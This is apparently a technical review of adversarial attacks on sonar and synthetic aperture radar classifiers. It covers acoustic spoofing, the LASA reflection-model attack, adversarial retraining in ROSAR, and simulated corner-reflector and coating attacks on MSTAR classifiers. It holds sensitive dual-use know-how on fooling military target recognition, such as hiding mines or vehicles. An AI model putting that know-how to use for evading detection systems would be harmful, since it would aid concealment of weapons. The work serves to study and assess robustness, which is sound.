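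Moving an object changes how its echo combines with those from the seabed, and small movements change the speckle unpredictably. The seabed also changes as currents move sand and animals disturb it. In *Challenges of automated change detection in repeat-pass SAS imagery*, Midtgaard, Sæbø and Warakagoda explain that comparing two surveys of the same area is hard because the scene may have changed, the sonar may have recorded it differently and the images may not line up. Survey operators face these problems even when they use their own equipment and try to obtain matching images, and an attacker has less control over these factors than they do.

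### Adding sound to the water

An attacker could instead use an underwater sound source near the object. The source can drown out the echoes even if it is much weaker than the sonar's transmitter, because its sound travels only one way. Doubling the distance cuts the amplitude of that sound to about half. An echo spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts its amplitude to about a quarter.

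Making a convincing false echo is much harder. A point 100 metres from the vehicle at the middle of the aperture is 1.12 metres farther away when the vehicle is at either end. The round-trip time therefore varies by 1.5 milliseconds, and the false echo has to match that variation closely because an error of 5 microseconds reverses its phase. A device that repeats each ping produces the right variation for its own position. But any delay inside the device makes the false echo appear farther away, where the correct variation is smaller, so the echo blurs in the image.

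Even a well-timed repeater would produce only a bright point or smear, while a believable object needs a highlight of the right shape and usually a shadow. Added sound can fill in a shadow but can't easily create one. It would have to cancel the seabed echoes throughout the dark area, which would mean matching the phase of the speckle in hundreds or thousands of cells at once.

Sound that doesn't resemble the ping loses much of its effect during processing. Matched filtering concentrates a 10-millisecond echo into a peak 300 times shorter but leaves unrelated noise spread out. Beamforming then adds the returns from 150 pings. A matching echo grows 150-fold in amplitude, while noise that differs from ping to ping grows only about 12-fold. An attacker can overcome this with enough power but gains no control over the result.

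Sound reflecting off the sea surface and seabed arrives as delayed copies, called multipath. Kirsteins (2004), in *Blind separation of interference for synthetic aperture sonar*, calls multipath a major source of interference for SAS at long range in shallow water. A false echo would also have delayed copies, and waves on the sea surface would change them from one ping to the next.

Coherence, a measure of how closely two recordings match on a scale from 0 to 1, can reveal some of these effects. Hansen's *Robust synthetic aperture sonar for autonomous underwater vehicles* converts a coherence γ into a signal-to-noise ratio of γ/(1 − γ), so at 0.9 the signal is nine times as strong as the noise, and at 0.5 they are equal. In data from one shallow-water survey, some patches of seabed looked bright but had low coherence, which indicated multipath that would have been hard to spot in the sonar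 image alone.

A sonar with two rows of receivers, one above the other, can also estimate the height of each point from the phase difference between the rows. An attacker's sound, played from one source, may give the wrong height for the place where it appears in the image. *Deceptive Jamming Detection for SAR Based on Cross-Track Interferometry* applies this idea to radar. In its simulations, the method identifies false targets because their phase difference is nearly constant. The same check might work for SAS.

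### Disruption and chosen mistakes

Disrupting an image is much easier than making a classifier return a particular wrong label. An attacker can disrupt the image with enough interference to blur it or hide the echoes. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker has to produce an image that looks normal enough to use and contains the features the classifier associates with that label. A blurred image may also cause mistakes, but the attacker can't choose which ones.

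Many things already disrupt sonar by accident. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) lists noise from the vehicle, multipath, other sonars, marine life and speckle among the causes. A multibeam sonar measures the depth of the seabed in many directions at once. Interference can raise the noise across the full width of its survey, as Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Acoustic Interference* explains, because every receiver contributes to every beam.

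Operators have a good chance of noticing this kind of damage. In *Intensive resolution measurement with the SAMDIS*, Burlet, Le Gall and colleagues describe a bad SAS image as relatively easy to recognise from signs such as strong sidelobes, saturation, blur and low contrast. A mine-hunting team could then survey the area again. The delay might be all the attacker wanted, but it is a different result from making the software classify a mine as a rock.

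None of this work on interference tested a SAS classifier. Kirsteins tried to separate natural multipath from the wanted signal, and the Lamont-Doherty guidance is about finding faults in multibeam sonars. Researchers have fooled sonar classifiers by editing stored images, but those attacks are not subject to the physical limits described here.

### Designing an attack without the sonar

An attacker who wants to optimise a physical change needs a model of the sonar, and SAS systems vary a lot. Hansen's chapter lists several designs from around 2010. The last column shows how much the phase of an echo changes if its reflector moves 3.75 millimetres:

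| Centre frequency | Wavelength | Length of receiver row | Maximum range | Phase change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 kHz | 86 mm | 0.6 m | 100 m | 32° |
| 60 kHz | 25 mm | 4.3 m | 1,500 m | 108° |
| 100 kHz | 15 mm | 1.2 or 2 m | 200 or 300 m | 180° |
| 150 kHz | 10 mm | 0.6 m | 100 m | 270° |
| 300 kHz | 5 mm | 1.2 m | 200 m | 540°, equivalent to 180° |

The first and fourth rows belong to the same dual-frequency sonar, so a change designed for one of its images might have a quite different effect in the other. The attacker may also not know the vehicle's course, height or speed, or how the software weights the aperture, sharpens the image and converts echo strength to grey levels. Averaging over these possibilities with EOT would favour coarse changes, but their effect on any particular sonar would be weaker.

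The simulation also has to be accurate enough. Blanford and Williams used their in-air sonar to record seven plastic spheres on a flat board and, separately, a rough layer of plastic pellets, then simulated the same scenes with carefully matched settings. They trained 14 small neural networks to tell the measured SAS images from the simulated ones. The networks were very good or perfect at this for the spheres. For the pellets, most networks would have ranked a random pair of real and simulated images correctly about 99% of the time or better.

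The networks were worse at telling real spheres from simulated ones when the researchers added the same measured background to both. A complex scene may therefore hide some of a simulator's faults. The experiment did not include an attack, and the differences the networks detected may not affect a mine classifier. Still, the scenes were far simpler than a real seabed, and the researchers tightly controlled the sonar's motion and measured the air temperature and humidity at every ping. An attacker's simulation of an unfamiliar sonar at sea would almost certainly be less accurate.

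Simpler simulators leave out phase. *Physics-Informed Simulation Framework for Realistic Sonar Image Generation and Statistical Validation* (Basha and Nambiar, 2026) multiplies the reflectivity of each surface by its illumination, then adds random noise and speckle. The simulated images match the fine texture of real sonar images well, but they match overall brightness less well, particularly for ships, whose long shadows are difficult to reproduce. Such a simulator could help an attacker study large highlights and shadows. But moving a reflector by 3.75 millimetres, which could turn a bright pixel dark in a real image, would hardly change the simulated one.

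## Adversarial tests on sonar data

Researchers have published very few adversarial tests on sonar. When Aubard and colleagues reviewed deep learning for sonar in December 2024, they found four papers on adversarial methods, one of them from Aubard's own group. All four deal with recorded data. No published attack on a sonar classifier in the water is known, either from that review or since, though a navy that ran such a test might well keep the results secret.

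Only one of the four papers, *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), used any SAS images. It describes a method for training a detector to cope better with speckle, rather than an attack. During training, a small extra network takes the features the detector has extracted from each candidate object and predicts how much noise to add to them. The noise amplitude follows a Rayleigh distribution, as speckle amplitude does.

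The training minimises the sum of the detector's errors on clean features, its errors on noisy ones and the disagreement between the two. No term rewards the extra network for causing mistakes, so the noise isn't adversarial in the usual sense. The method raised the detector's mAP by 8.9%, but the evidence is weak. Ma and colleagues collected 216 sonar images of shipwrecks, plane wrecks and corpses from photo-sharing sites and cropped 25 samples from each, so their 1,200 test samples came from only 48 original images.

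### LASA and its reflection model

The Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA) makes more use of physics than the other three. Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023) objected in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* that existing attacks were designed for optical images and ignored how sonar images form. A table in Aubard's review credits LASA to "M. Shell et al., 2021", apparently by mistake, since the review's reference list names Ma, Jiang and Yu.

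A Lambertian surface looks equally bright from every direction, so its brightness depends on how much sound reaches it and how directly. A common form of the model for side-scan sonar is

I = Φ · R · cos θ,

where I is the brightness of a pixel, Φ the strength of the sound reaching that spot and R its reflectivity. θ is the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface.

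LASA likewise splits an image into three parameters, adjusts them to mislead the classifier and recombines them into a new image. The adjustment uses the chain rule. For reflectivity in the formula above, it gives

∂L/∂R = ∂L/∂I · Φ cos θ,

where L is the classifier's error. The first factor on the right is the effect of the pixel on the error, and Φ cos θ is the effect of reflectivity on the pixel. Changing the reflectivity has the most effect where strong sound strikes the surface directly, and none in a complete shadow, where Φ is zero.

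Ma, Jiang and Yu built a collection of side-scan sonar images in three categories and attacked ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. A single-step attack cut its accuracy to 7.31%, and a multi-step attack cut it to 0.00%. Random guessing among three equally common categories would be right about a third of the time, so even the single-step attack pushed the classifier towards wrong answers rather than just hiding information from it. An attack aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded 97.03% of the time.

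Ma, Jiang and Yu report that LASA far outperformed existing attacks. Such comparisons depend on how much each attack may change the image. An attack that can raise each of the three factors in the formula by 10% can make a pixel 33% brighter (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331). A conventional attack with a 10% limit on each pixel can make it only 10% brighter.

### From a formula to the seabed

LASA starts with a stored image and ends with one, which makes it a digital attack. The reflection formula also restricts the attacker less than it seems to. To give any pixel outside a shadow a new brightness I′, the attacker can set its reflectivity to

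R′ = I′ / (Φ cos θ).

If every pixel can have its own reflectivity, the attacker can draw almost any pattern, much as in an ordinary digital attack.

Suppose the attack requires a pixel to be 20% brighter, at a spot that the sound strikes at 60° from the normal. The attacker could replace the surface with a material that scatters 20% more sound, or tilt the spot about 7° towards the sonar, because cos 53° is 20% larger than cos 60°. The attacker could do either with one large panel, but an optimised image may need a different change at every pixel.

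The tilts also have to fit together into one surface. If each spot is 5 centimetres wide, a 7° tilt raises its far edge by 6 millimetres. Ten spots in a row make a slope 6 centimetres high, and the surface has to come down again behind it, which darkens other pixels. The remaining factor, Φ, depends mostly on the sonar and the water, which the attacker doesn't control.

An attacker can't determine all three factors from a single brightness value either. A moderately bright pixel may come from a weak reflector facing the sonar or a strong one tilted away, and the attacker needs to know which before altering the pixel.

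The formula does not include speckle. Changing a surface's reflectivity also doesn't remove the object's shadow. According to *A Novel Context-Adaptive Fusion of Shadow and Highlight Regions* (2025), shadows can be the more reliable clue in side-scan images, particularly for mine-like objects.

LASA also edits one view at a time, whereas a simulated physical attack would have to change the shape or material of the scene and then produce new images of it from several courses. Researchers have done this for radar by simulating reflectors around targets.

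### Attacking a detector in order to retrain it

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) attacked a model for detecting harbour walls in side-scan sonar images to find its weaknesses, then retrained it on the images that had fooled it. The sonar images came from a small underwater vehicle in the Portuguese harbour of Leixões.

The researchers defined two safety properties, which are conditions that the detector should withstand. Under the first, it must keep its detection when every pixel x changes by up to a fraction ε of its value:

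(1 − ε)x ≤ x′ ≤ (1 + ε)x.

The second property restricts the attacker to darkening a random set of horizontal lines. This imitates a real fault that occurred during a storm, when the sonar's transducer kept coming out of the water and left black lines across the images.

A program searched for changes that broke each property, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a perturbation in many small steps. It then narrowed down how large a change the detector could withstand. If the program found no successful attack within two minutes, the researchers treated the detector as safe at that level, but they acknowledge that this is not a proof. These were the median limits:

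| Type of change | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, up or down | 0.73% | 1.37% |
| Selected lines, darker only | 4.6% | 6.4% |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 1.85%" matches the difference in the bottom row before rounding. The relative improvement is larger, since the retrained detector withstood about 40% more darkening and nearly twice as much change to every pixel. But both limits are still tiny. Optimised darkening of the lines by about 5% was enough to fool the original detector, whereas a real black line loses the whole signal.

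Speckle would hide a 1% change made on the seabed, so the result is evidence only of the detector's sensitivity to a well-chosen pattern.

Retraining also had a drawback. The next table compares the original detector with the version retrained on images with changes to every pixel, using three sets of real images. It lists correct detections as a percentage of the areas marked in the images and false detections as a count.

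| Images | Correct, original | Correct, retrained | False, original | False, retrained | AP, original | AP, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal survey | 82% | 54% | 76 | 15 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| At the surface in wind | 59% | 37% | 28 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Storm, with black lines | 74% | 53% | 143 | 32 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Aubard and colleagues interpret the fall in false detections as a sign of less overfitting and call the retrained detectors more reliable. The slight rise in average precision supports this, but much of the change seems to come from the detectors reporting fewer objects overall. Raising the original detector's confidence threshold would also have removed false detections along with some correct ones, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. For a vehicle that relies on the detector to avoid a harbour wall, extra false detections may be preferable to missed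 ones.

This caution may also have inflated the robustness results. The program attacked only the areas that a detector had found. If the retrained detector no longer found the difficult areas, its median limit would rise even with no gain in robustness on the rest.

The group also retrained the detector on images with adversarial patches pasted over the marked areas. The patches came from an attack on a different detector, YOLOv5. Retraining on patches helped less than retraining on PGD attacks. The median limit for changes to every pixel rose to 1.00%, but the mean fell from 1.07% to 0.98%.

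### Spectrograms of ship noise

Passive sonar listens without sending out pings. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, attacked networks that identify a ship's type from its noise. The software first turns each recording into a Mel-spectrogram, which shows how the sound's energy is spread over time and frequency, using a frequency scale modelled on human hearing.

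Feng and colleagues had full access to the networks and added small perturbations to spectrograms from two collections of real recordings. One collection contained cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs, and the other had four broader groups of vessels and a class for background noise. With the stronger perturbations, projected gradient descent (PGD) cut the networks' accuracy by about 70% on both collections. They also found that a more compact description of the sound, or a different scaling of the spectrogram, could make the networks more robust.

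A digital attack can darken any cell of the spectrogram directly, but an attacker at sea would have to add sound to the water. The effect of that sound would depend on its phase, as with a reflector added to a SAS scene. To darken a cell, the attacker would need to set the phase so that the sound cancels the ship's noise at the receiver, and a receiver elsewhere would record a different phase.

Software also usually computes the spectrogram from overlapping stretches of sound, so one added sound affects several neighbouring cells. Even a successful attack at sea would provide little evidence about imaging sonar, because passive recognition involves no echoes, highlights or shadows.

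### Failures without an attacker

The best evidence on SAS networks comes from tests without optimised attacks. Gerg and Monga (2022), in *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, changed SAS images in ways that could plausibly occur in a survey and found that networks were easy to fool, although people could still interpret the images easily.

One of the changes was quadratic phase error, which is common in SAS. The software misjudges the phase of the echoes by

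φ(u) = a·u²,

where u is the distance from the middle of the synthetic aperture and a sets the size of the error. Echoes recorded twice as far from the middle have four times the error, and the image blurs along the track. A wrong value for the speed of sound produces an error of this kind, so a network may fail simply because the water was warmer than the operators assumed.

Gerg and Monga also inserted real targets into real backgrounds that had not been paired with those targets in training. This fooled networks too, although joining two images may leave traces at the edges that affect a network's output. Performance varied widely with the network's design and training.

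Many of the networks relied almost entirely on coarse features, such as large bright and dark areas. This would help a physical attacker, who can realistically make only coarse changes, but Gerg and Monga did not test altered objects.

A more extreme failure involves SubPipe, a collection of pipeline images that Álvarez Tuñón and colleagues published in 2024. According to Aubard and colleagues, a detector scored 98% average precision on its training data but only 15% on data from another date and vehicle altitude. Their review shows two images of the same place, taken by the same sonar at the same frequency, in which the pipeline and its shadow differ in size.

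Some of that gap may come from memorisation, because a detector usually does better on images it has trained on. Testing it on images from the first survey that it had not trained on would show how much of the gap came from the new conditions.

Suppose someone had altered the pipeline before the second survey and the detector had then scored 10%. The attack would account for only 5 points of the 88-point drop from 98%, because the detector scored 15% without any attack. To measure the attack's effect, researchers would have to record an unaltered pipeline under the same conditions. They would also need to record a randomly altered one, as the tests of thermal clothing and car stickers did, to find out whether optimising the alteration had helped.

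### A loudspeaker and a listening drone

The closest evidence on attacks that emit sound comes from a simulation in air. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) studied a drone that locates itself in a known room from the sound of its own rotors. Microphones around the drone record this sound and its echoes off the walls, and a neural network estimates the drone's position from the recording. The attacker plays a sound from a loudspeaker in the room.

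The attacker controls the sound s that the loudspeaker emits, but each microphone receives r ∗ s, where r describes the direct path and all the reflections between the loudspeaker and that microphone. Shor's team used a neural network to predict r for any two positions. Because this network is differentiable, a program could adjust the emitted sound by following gradients through both the network and the localisation model. The program searched for one repeating mixture of tones that would work wherever the drone was.

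At the highest permitted volume, which was at most half the average level of the drone's own sound, the position error rose from just under 5% of the room's size to 37.4%. In a square room, always guessing the center would give a typical error of 29% along each axis, or 41% in straight-line distance. The attacked drone therefore did little better than a fixed guess, and perhaps worse.

The choice of tones mattered, since even the strongest white noise tested raised the error to only 14.7%. In one test, the attack made the drone place itself at the attacker's chosen point from almost anywhere in the room. Other targeted attacks worked poorly.

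The drone could counter the attack by shifting the timing of its rotors. This shifts the drone's own sound but not the loudspeaker's, so software can separate the two. With this defense, the error fell below 6%. The process takes several seconds for each recovered sound, and Shor and colleagues expect it to work only against sources that stay still and don't adapt.

The drone study provides only limited evidence about sonar. The attacker knew the room and the network, the drone's position had only two dimensions, and the setup used a single stationary loudspeaker with simple background noise. SAS processing also suppresses sound that doesn't match the sonar's own pings. The study's wavelengths were more than ten times longer than those of a 100 kHz sonar in water, so small errors in the modelled sound paths mattered less. To use the same method at sea, an attacker would need a far more precise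 model of how sound travels through the water.

### Why there are so few sonar tests

Cost is one reason for the lack of tests in water. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a research vessel at $20,000 to $50,000 a day, and more than $100,000 for some deep-sea work. Comparing unaltered, randomly altered and optimised versions of an object, with ten passes of each version on each of eight courses, would take 240 passes. At six passes an hour, that is four ten-hour days, or $80,000 to $200,000 of ship time, for one object on one type of seabed.

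Some tests can cost less. Aubard's group recorded the ROSAR images in a harbour using a vehicle small enough for people to carry, and a similar set-up might be enough for a first attack on a side-scan detector.

The shortage of data also limits tests on stored images. Of the 19 open sonar datasets that Aubard and colleagues compare, only one consists of SAS images. Its 129 images are labelled for mud, seagrass, rocks and sand, but not for mines or wrecks that an attack might try to hide. Side-scan datasets are larger. One for mine detection has 1,170 images, and SubPipe has 10,030. But sonar has no standard benchmark, so researchers often test on their own collections, which makes their results hard to compare.

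The in-air sonar that Blanford and Williams used could provide an intermediate step. They note that working in air gives more control and costs considerably less than working underwater. Researchers could place an altered object in front of the sonar and form an image from real echoes, which would include the speckle and phase effects that LASA leaves out. This would work better for testing changes in shape than in material, because almost any hard solid reflects nearly all the airborne sound that hits it, while in water the reflection depends much more on the material.

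## Evidence from synthetic aperture radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is the imaging method most similar to synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) for which researchers have simulated physical attacks in detail. Like SAS, it combines echoes recorded by a moving sensor, including their phases, into one image. Radar researchers also have a public image collection, MSTAR, of a kind that sonar researchers lack. US defence research agencies recorded it in the 1990s, and it shows ten types of military vehicle from all sides, in steps of about one degree.

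Most of the radar attacks target classifiers trained on the MSTAR dataset. Without an attack, these classifiers label more than 95% of MSTAR images correctly. Radar papers usually call the attack success rate the "fooling rate".

### From pixel noise to scattering models

The early attacks on radar classifiers used methods designed for photographs and added faint noise to stored images. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, objected that this noise looks nothing like a radar echo. They built their changes from a standard model of how simple shapes scatter radio waves:

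E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp[ −j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ) ] · sinc[ (2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀) ] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ).

Here f is the frequency, f₀ the radar's centre frequency, φ the viewing angle, c the speed of light and j the imaginary unit. A is the strength of the echo, and x and y give the scatterer's position. The first exponential converts that position into a phase, with 4π instead of 2π because the wave travels to the scatterer and back. L and φ₀ are the length and direction of a long scatterer, such as an edge. The other two parameters, α and γ, control how the echo changes with frequency and angle.

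An attacker using one scatterer chooses at most seven numbers, compared with 7,744 when changing every pixel of an 88-by-88 image. Peng's program turns the scatterer's echo into an image, adds it to the stored image of a vehicle and adjusts the scatterer's numbers to increase the classifier's error.

On 1,000 MSTAR images, one scatterer fooled eight networks 53.7% of the time on average, two scatterers 77.1% and three 87.2%. The single-scatterer attack remained more effective after filtering than most pixel attacks. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value from its neighbourhood, reduced the single-scatterer attack's fooling rate to 40.1%, while it reduced a PGD pixel attack's rate from 42.4% to 3.1%.

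This robustness may not come from the scattering formula. One of the pixel attacks in the comparison, which smooths its changes and confines them to part of the image, still fooled the networks 69.2% of the time after median filtering. Broad changes probably survive because a filter removes less of them, whether or not they resemble a radar echo.

Peng's attack is digital. In its last step, the program adds the scatterer's brightness to that of the stored image. A real radar would combine the two echoes before calculating brightness, so a reflector could darken a pixel as well as brighten it, as in SAS. Peng and colleagues argue that adding images is equivalent to adding signals, but this is true only for images that still contain phase.

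The software rescales each image to its brightest point, so a scatterer stronger than anything on the vehicle makes the vehicle look darker, much as automatic gain control does in a thermal camera. This darkening may help explain why allowing stronger scatterers raised the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 79.3% in a smaller test.

A classifier that resists pixel noise may not resist scatterers. Peng's group trained a classifier on PGD attacks, and it correctly labelled 86.5% of PGD-attacked images but only 10.9% of images with three adversarial scatterers.

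Researchers still work on stored images. Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, looked for the best compromise between fooling a classifier and keeping the image natural-looking. The one they chose cut accuracy to 28.81%. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that warps the image instead of adding noise.

### Vehicles with altered surfaces

In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) altered a simulated vehicle instead of its radar image. They represented each vehicle as a mesh of thousands of small surfaces, each with one coefficient for mirror-like reflection and another for diffuse scattering. RaySAR, an open-source simulator, traces rays as they bounce between these surfaces and uses the length of each path to place the echo in the image.

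The attack moves each coefficient F towards the value for the surrounding ground:

F(new) = (1 − w) · F(vehicle) + w · F(ground).

The program chooses the weight w for every surface, so the result is a kind of radar camouflage. The RaySAR simulator can't provide derivatives, so the program estimates them by changing w slightly and rerunning the simulation.

For a mesh of 50,000 surfaces with two coefficients each, estimating every derivative separately would take 100,001 simulations per viewing angle for each update. Cui and colleagues divided the surfaces into 20 groups and worked on one group at a time. If the surfaces in a group change together, each simulation measures only their combined effect, which makes the search faster but coarser.

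The results varied widely between vehicles. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, which was 100% for every vehicle before the attack:

| Vehicle | Random surface changes | Optimised surface changes |
|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 | 100% | 0% |
| 2S1 | 89% | 3% |
| ZIL-131 | 100% | 14% |
| T-72 | 100% | 17% |
| ZSU-23-4 | 100% | 81% |
| BTR-60 | 100% | 100% |

Comparison with the random changes shows that the optimisation mattered for most vehicles. But each percentage comes from only 36 views, ten degrees apart, which the program had also used to design the attack. When the researchers tested the T-72 design at every degree, the average fooling rate across ten classifiers was 84% over one 60-degree range of directions and 48% over another. The type of network mattered even more. With a separate design for each network, the attack fooled one convolutional network in every view but a Vision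 Transformer in only 17% of views.

The paper's title places the attack in the "Real Physics domain", but RaySAR simulated every image, including those used to train the classifiers. The program could also use any coefficient between the vehicle's and the ground's, and the researchers did not test whether real coatings could provide those values.

*SAR-PATT* (2024), from the same department at Central South University in China, works in the opposite order. Its program first changes the strength of individual simulated echoes, for which it can calculate derivatives. It then traces each echo back to a surface and searches for a scattering coefficient that would produce the new strength. This step loses some detail because a large surface may produce several echoes but has only one coefficient.

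The paper reports separate fooling rates for the "digital world" and the "physical world", averaged over six networks. For a car, the rate was 99.0% in the digital test and 97.9% in the physical one. For a jeep, whose mesh had the fewest surfaces, the rate fell from 77.1% to 67.0%. The "physical" results come from RaySAR images of the altered 3D models, so the physical attack was simulated.

The RaySAR simulator produced all the training images of the three vehicles under attack, while a real radar recorded those of the other ten classes. A classifier could learn to recognise the simulator's style as well as the vehicles' shapes, so the results may not apply to radar images of real cars and jeeps. The paper suggests absorbing materials and reflectors for building the attack but tests neither, and it leaves designs that work from many views to future research.

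### Reflectors and an unknown viewing direction

Corner reflectors would be much easier to deploy than thousands of surfaces with individually chosen coefficients. A corner reflector has three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar wave that enters it can bounce off all three plates and return towards the radar. At the MSTAR radar's frequency, a reflector with square plates 0.3 metres wide can return as much signal as a metal sphere 20 metres across.

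In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) calculated how such reflectors could fool a classifier when the attacker doesn't know the radar's viewing direction. The preprint first appeared in November 2025 as *SAAIPAA*. The revised title more accurately describes the work as "simulating" physical attacks.

The reflector model adds up the wave's reflections along fifteen possible paths, three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. It builds on a method from 1995 whose predictions agreed closely with measurements of real reflectors. The program simulates the echo of every radar pulse, processes the echoes as the radar would and adds the resulting image to a real MSTAR image of the vehicle.

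Each reflector returns a strong signal over about 90° of viewing directions. Four reflectors, each turned 90° from the next, therefore cover the full circle. As the radar's direction changes, one reflector fades and the next appears. With m reflectors, the program chooses 1 + 3m numbers, or 13 for four reflectors: one compass direction for the whole set, plus a position and an upward tilt for each reflector. It looks for the values that maximise

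(1/N) Σ L( f( Oₙ(scene) + Oₙ(reflectors) ), y ),

where Oₙ is the radar image from direction n, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the classifier's error. This is EOT with a radar simulation as the sensor model.

The attacker needs to know the classifier's parameters and the radar's technical specifications, but not the viewing direction. The attacker must also be able to place reflectors precisely on and around the vehicle. If the vehicle moves, the reflectors left on the ground will be in the wrong places.

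These are the average fooling rates against AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images:

| Reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2% |
| Four, optimised using views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| Four, each free to face any direction | 47.3% |

The random reflectors also covered the full circle, so the gap of about 62 percentage points is good evidence that the reflectors' exact positions and tilts mattered in the simulation. The result in the last row is probably due to a weakness in the search method. An unrestricted search can still choose evenly spaced reflectors, so the best design available to it must be at least as good as the one that reached 69.1%.

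Knowing the viewing direction makes the attack much easier. A single reflector designed for one exact direction fooled a classifier up to 99.2% of the time, but only on the images used to design it. When the true direction could differ from the estimate by up to 45°, the rate fell to 47.3%. Lemeire and colleagues argue that earlier work on reflector attacks covered only the easier case, in which the direction is known. Designs made for AConvNet also fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool.

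The 69.1% figure has several limitations. All the MSTAR images of a given class in this test show the same vehicle on the same ground, so the test doesn't show whether a design for one T-72 would work on another. *SRAW-Attack* notes that the background also influences radar classifiers, so a different field might change the result. MSTAR images also have no absolute brightness scale. Lemeire's group assumed that a reflector facing the radar would be half as bright as the brightest part of a typical vehicle, but a real one could be brighter or dimmer.

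Lemeire and colleagues criticise Peng's attack because it may put scatterers in a vehicle's shadow, where they would receive no radar signal. But their own simulation leaves out shadows, so a reflector hidden behind the vehicle can still appear in the simulated image. It also leaves out waves that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector. Both omissions could matter, because the program may place reflectors right next to the vehicle.

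### A patch inspired by jamming

Instead of adding reflectors, an attacker could transmit a radio signal that alters the image. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, had this in mind when they designed a patch that dims a ship in a radar image. Their program subtracts the patch from the stored pixels:

attacked image = original image − patch.

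In a test on 100 stored images, the attack used full knowledge of the YOLOv5 detector and lowered its mAP from 97.9 to 37.2 out of 100. The share of ships the detector missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false detections rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image.

The best competing patch reduced mAP only to 64.0, but the comparison was uneven. The program used the correct labels to place the new patch directly on each ship, but placed the competing patches at random. The researchers also didn't test a patch that dims each ship evenly, so it is unclear how much the optimised pattern contributed.

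The test did not include a jamming signal, even in simulation. Zhang and colleagues propose a transmitter whose signal would combine with the ship's echoes to produce the same dimming. But the signal would have to arrive out of phase with the echoes from each part of the ship. Radar wavelengths are often only a few centimetres, and a ship rolling in the waves moves by more than that. Without precise phase control, the signal could brighten some parts of the ship instead. The result is therefore evidence only about a digital attack on a detector.

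### No trial with a real radar

No one seems to have published a trial, outdoors or in a laboratory, in which a radar recorded an optimised physical change and a classifier then misread the image. Lemeire and colleagues also say nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR. As with sonar, armed forces may have run trials without publishing them.

Cui and colleagues group *SATEN* (2023) with attacks that start from single stored images, although its full title mentions an "adversarial attack using targets", which might make it sound like an exception.

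The hardware evidence for these attacks therefore comes separately from real radar recordings of the MSTAR vehicles and earlier measurements of real corner reflectors. A trial would need to combine the two, taking radar images of a vehicle alone, with randomly placed reflectors and with optimised ones.

### How radar differs from sonar

The next table compares the radar in Lemeire's simulation with the 100 kHz sonar from the earlier worked example. The radar's aperture figures assume a resolution of 0.3 metres at a distance of 5,000 metres.

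| Property | Radar | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Wave speed | 300,000 km/s | 1.5 km/s |
| Wavelength | 31 mm | 15 mm |
| Platform speed | 50 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Distance to the target | 4,500–5,000 m | 100 m |
| Platform movement before the echo returns | 1.7 mm | 200 mm |
| Length of the synthetic aperture | 260 m | 30 m |
| Time to cover the aperture | 5 s | 20 s |
| Change in viewing direction over the aperture | 3° | 17° |
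| Bandwidth as a share of the centre frequency | 6% | 30% |
| Resolution | about 0.3 m | 25 mm |
| Reflector shift that reverses the echo's phase | 7.8 mm | 3.75 mm |

Despite the differences shown in the table, the two sensors could give a classifier a similar amount of detail to work with. A 7-metre tank spans about 23 radar cells, and a half-metre mine spans 20 sonar cells.

A more important difference is that the viewing direction changes by 17° while the sonar collects an image, but by only 3° for the radar. Lemeire's simulation treats the direction as constant during each image, which is reasonable for the radar but not for the sonar. If an attacker surrounded an underwater object with four corner reflectors, the sonar would pass from one reflector's range of directions into the next during a single image on about 19% of possible courses. Both reflectors would then contribute to only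 part of the aperture and appear weaker and more blurred. For the radar, this would happen on about 3% of courses.

Corner reflectors may also behave differently in water. The radar reflectors are about ten wavelengths wide but cover only one resolution cell, so they appear as points. In the sonar image, a reflector ten wavelengths wide would cover six cells. One small enough to fit in a single cell would be less than two wavelengths wide, too small for the simple bounce model to describe accurately.

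A thin sheet of metal blocks almost all of a radar wave, but sound can pass through it. A steel plate one millimetre thick lets through about a quarter of the energy of 100 kHz sound that hits it head-on. Sound can also make the plate vibrate and send out waves of its own. Silt, trapped air and marine growth would change the reflection further. The radar model covers none of these effects.

An attacker can predict a radar image more accurately than a sonar image because air slows radio waves by only about 0.03%, whereas the speed of sound in seawater can vary by 2% along the path. Aircraft can also measure their position by satellite, while an underwater vehicle has to estimate its motion largely from its sensors and the echoes. Turbulence and navigation errors still affect radar.

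Multipath, where a signal reaches the sensor by more than one route, affects both radar and sonar. When a radar images a vehicle from above, the extra routes mostly involve the vehicle and the ground around it, and RaySAR can simulate them. For sonar in shallow water, the moving sea surface adds routes that are much harder to predict.

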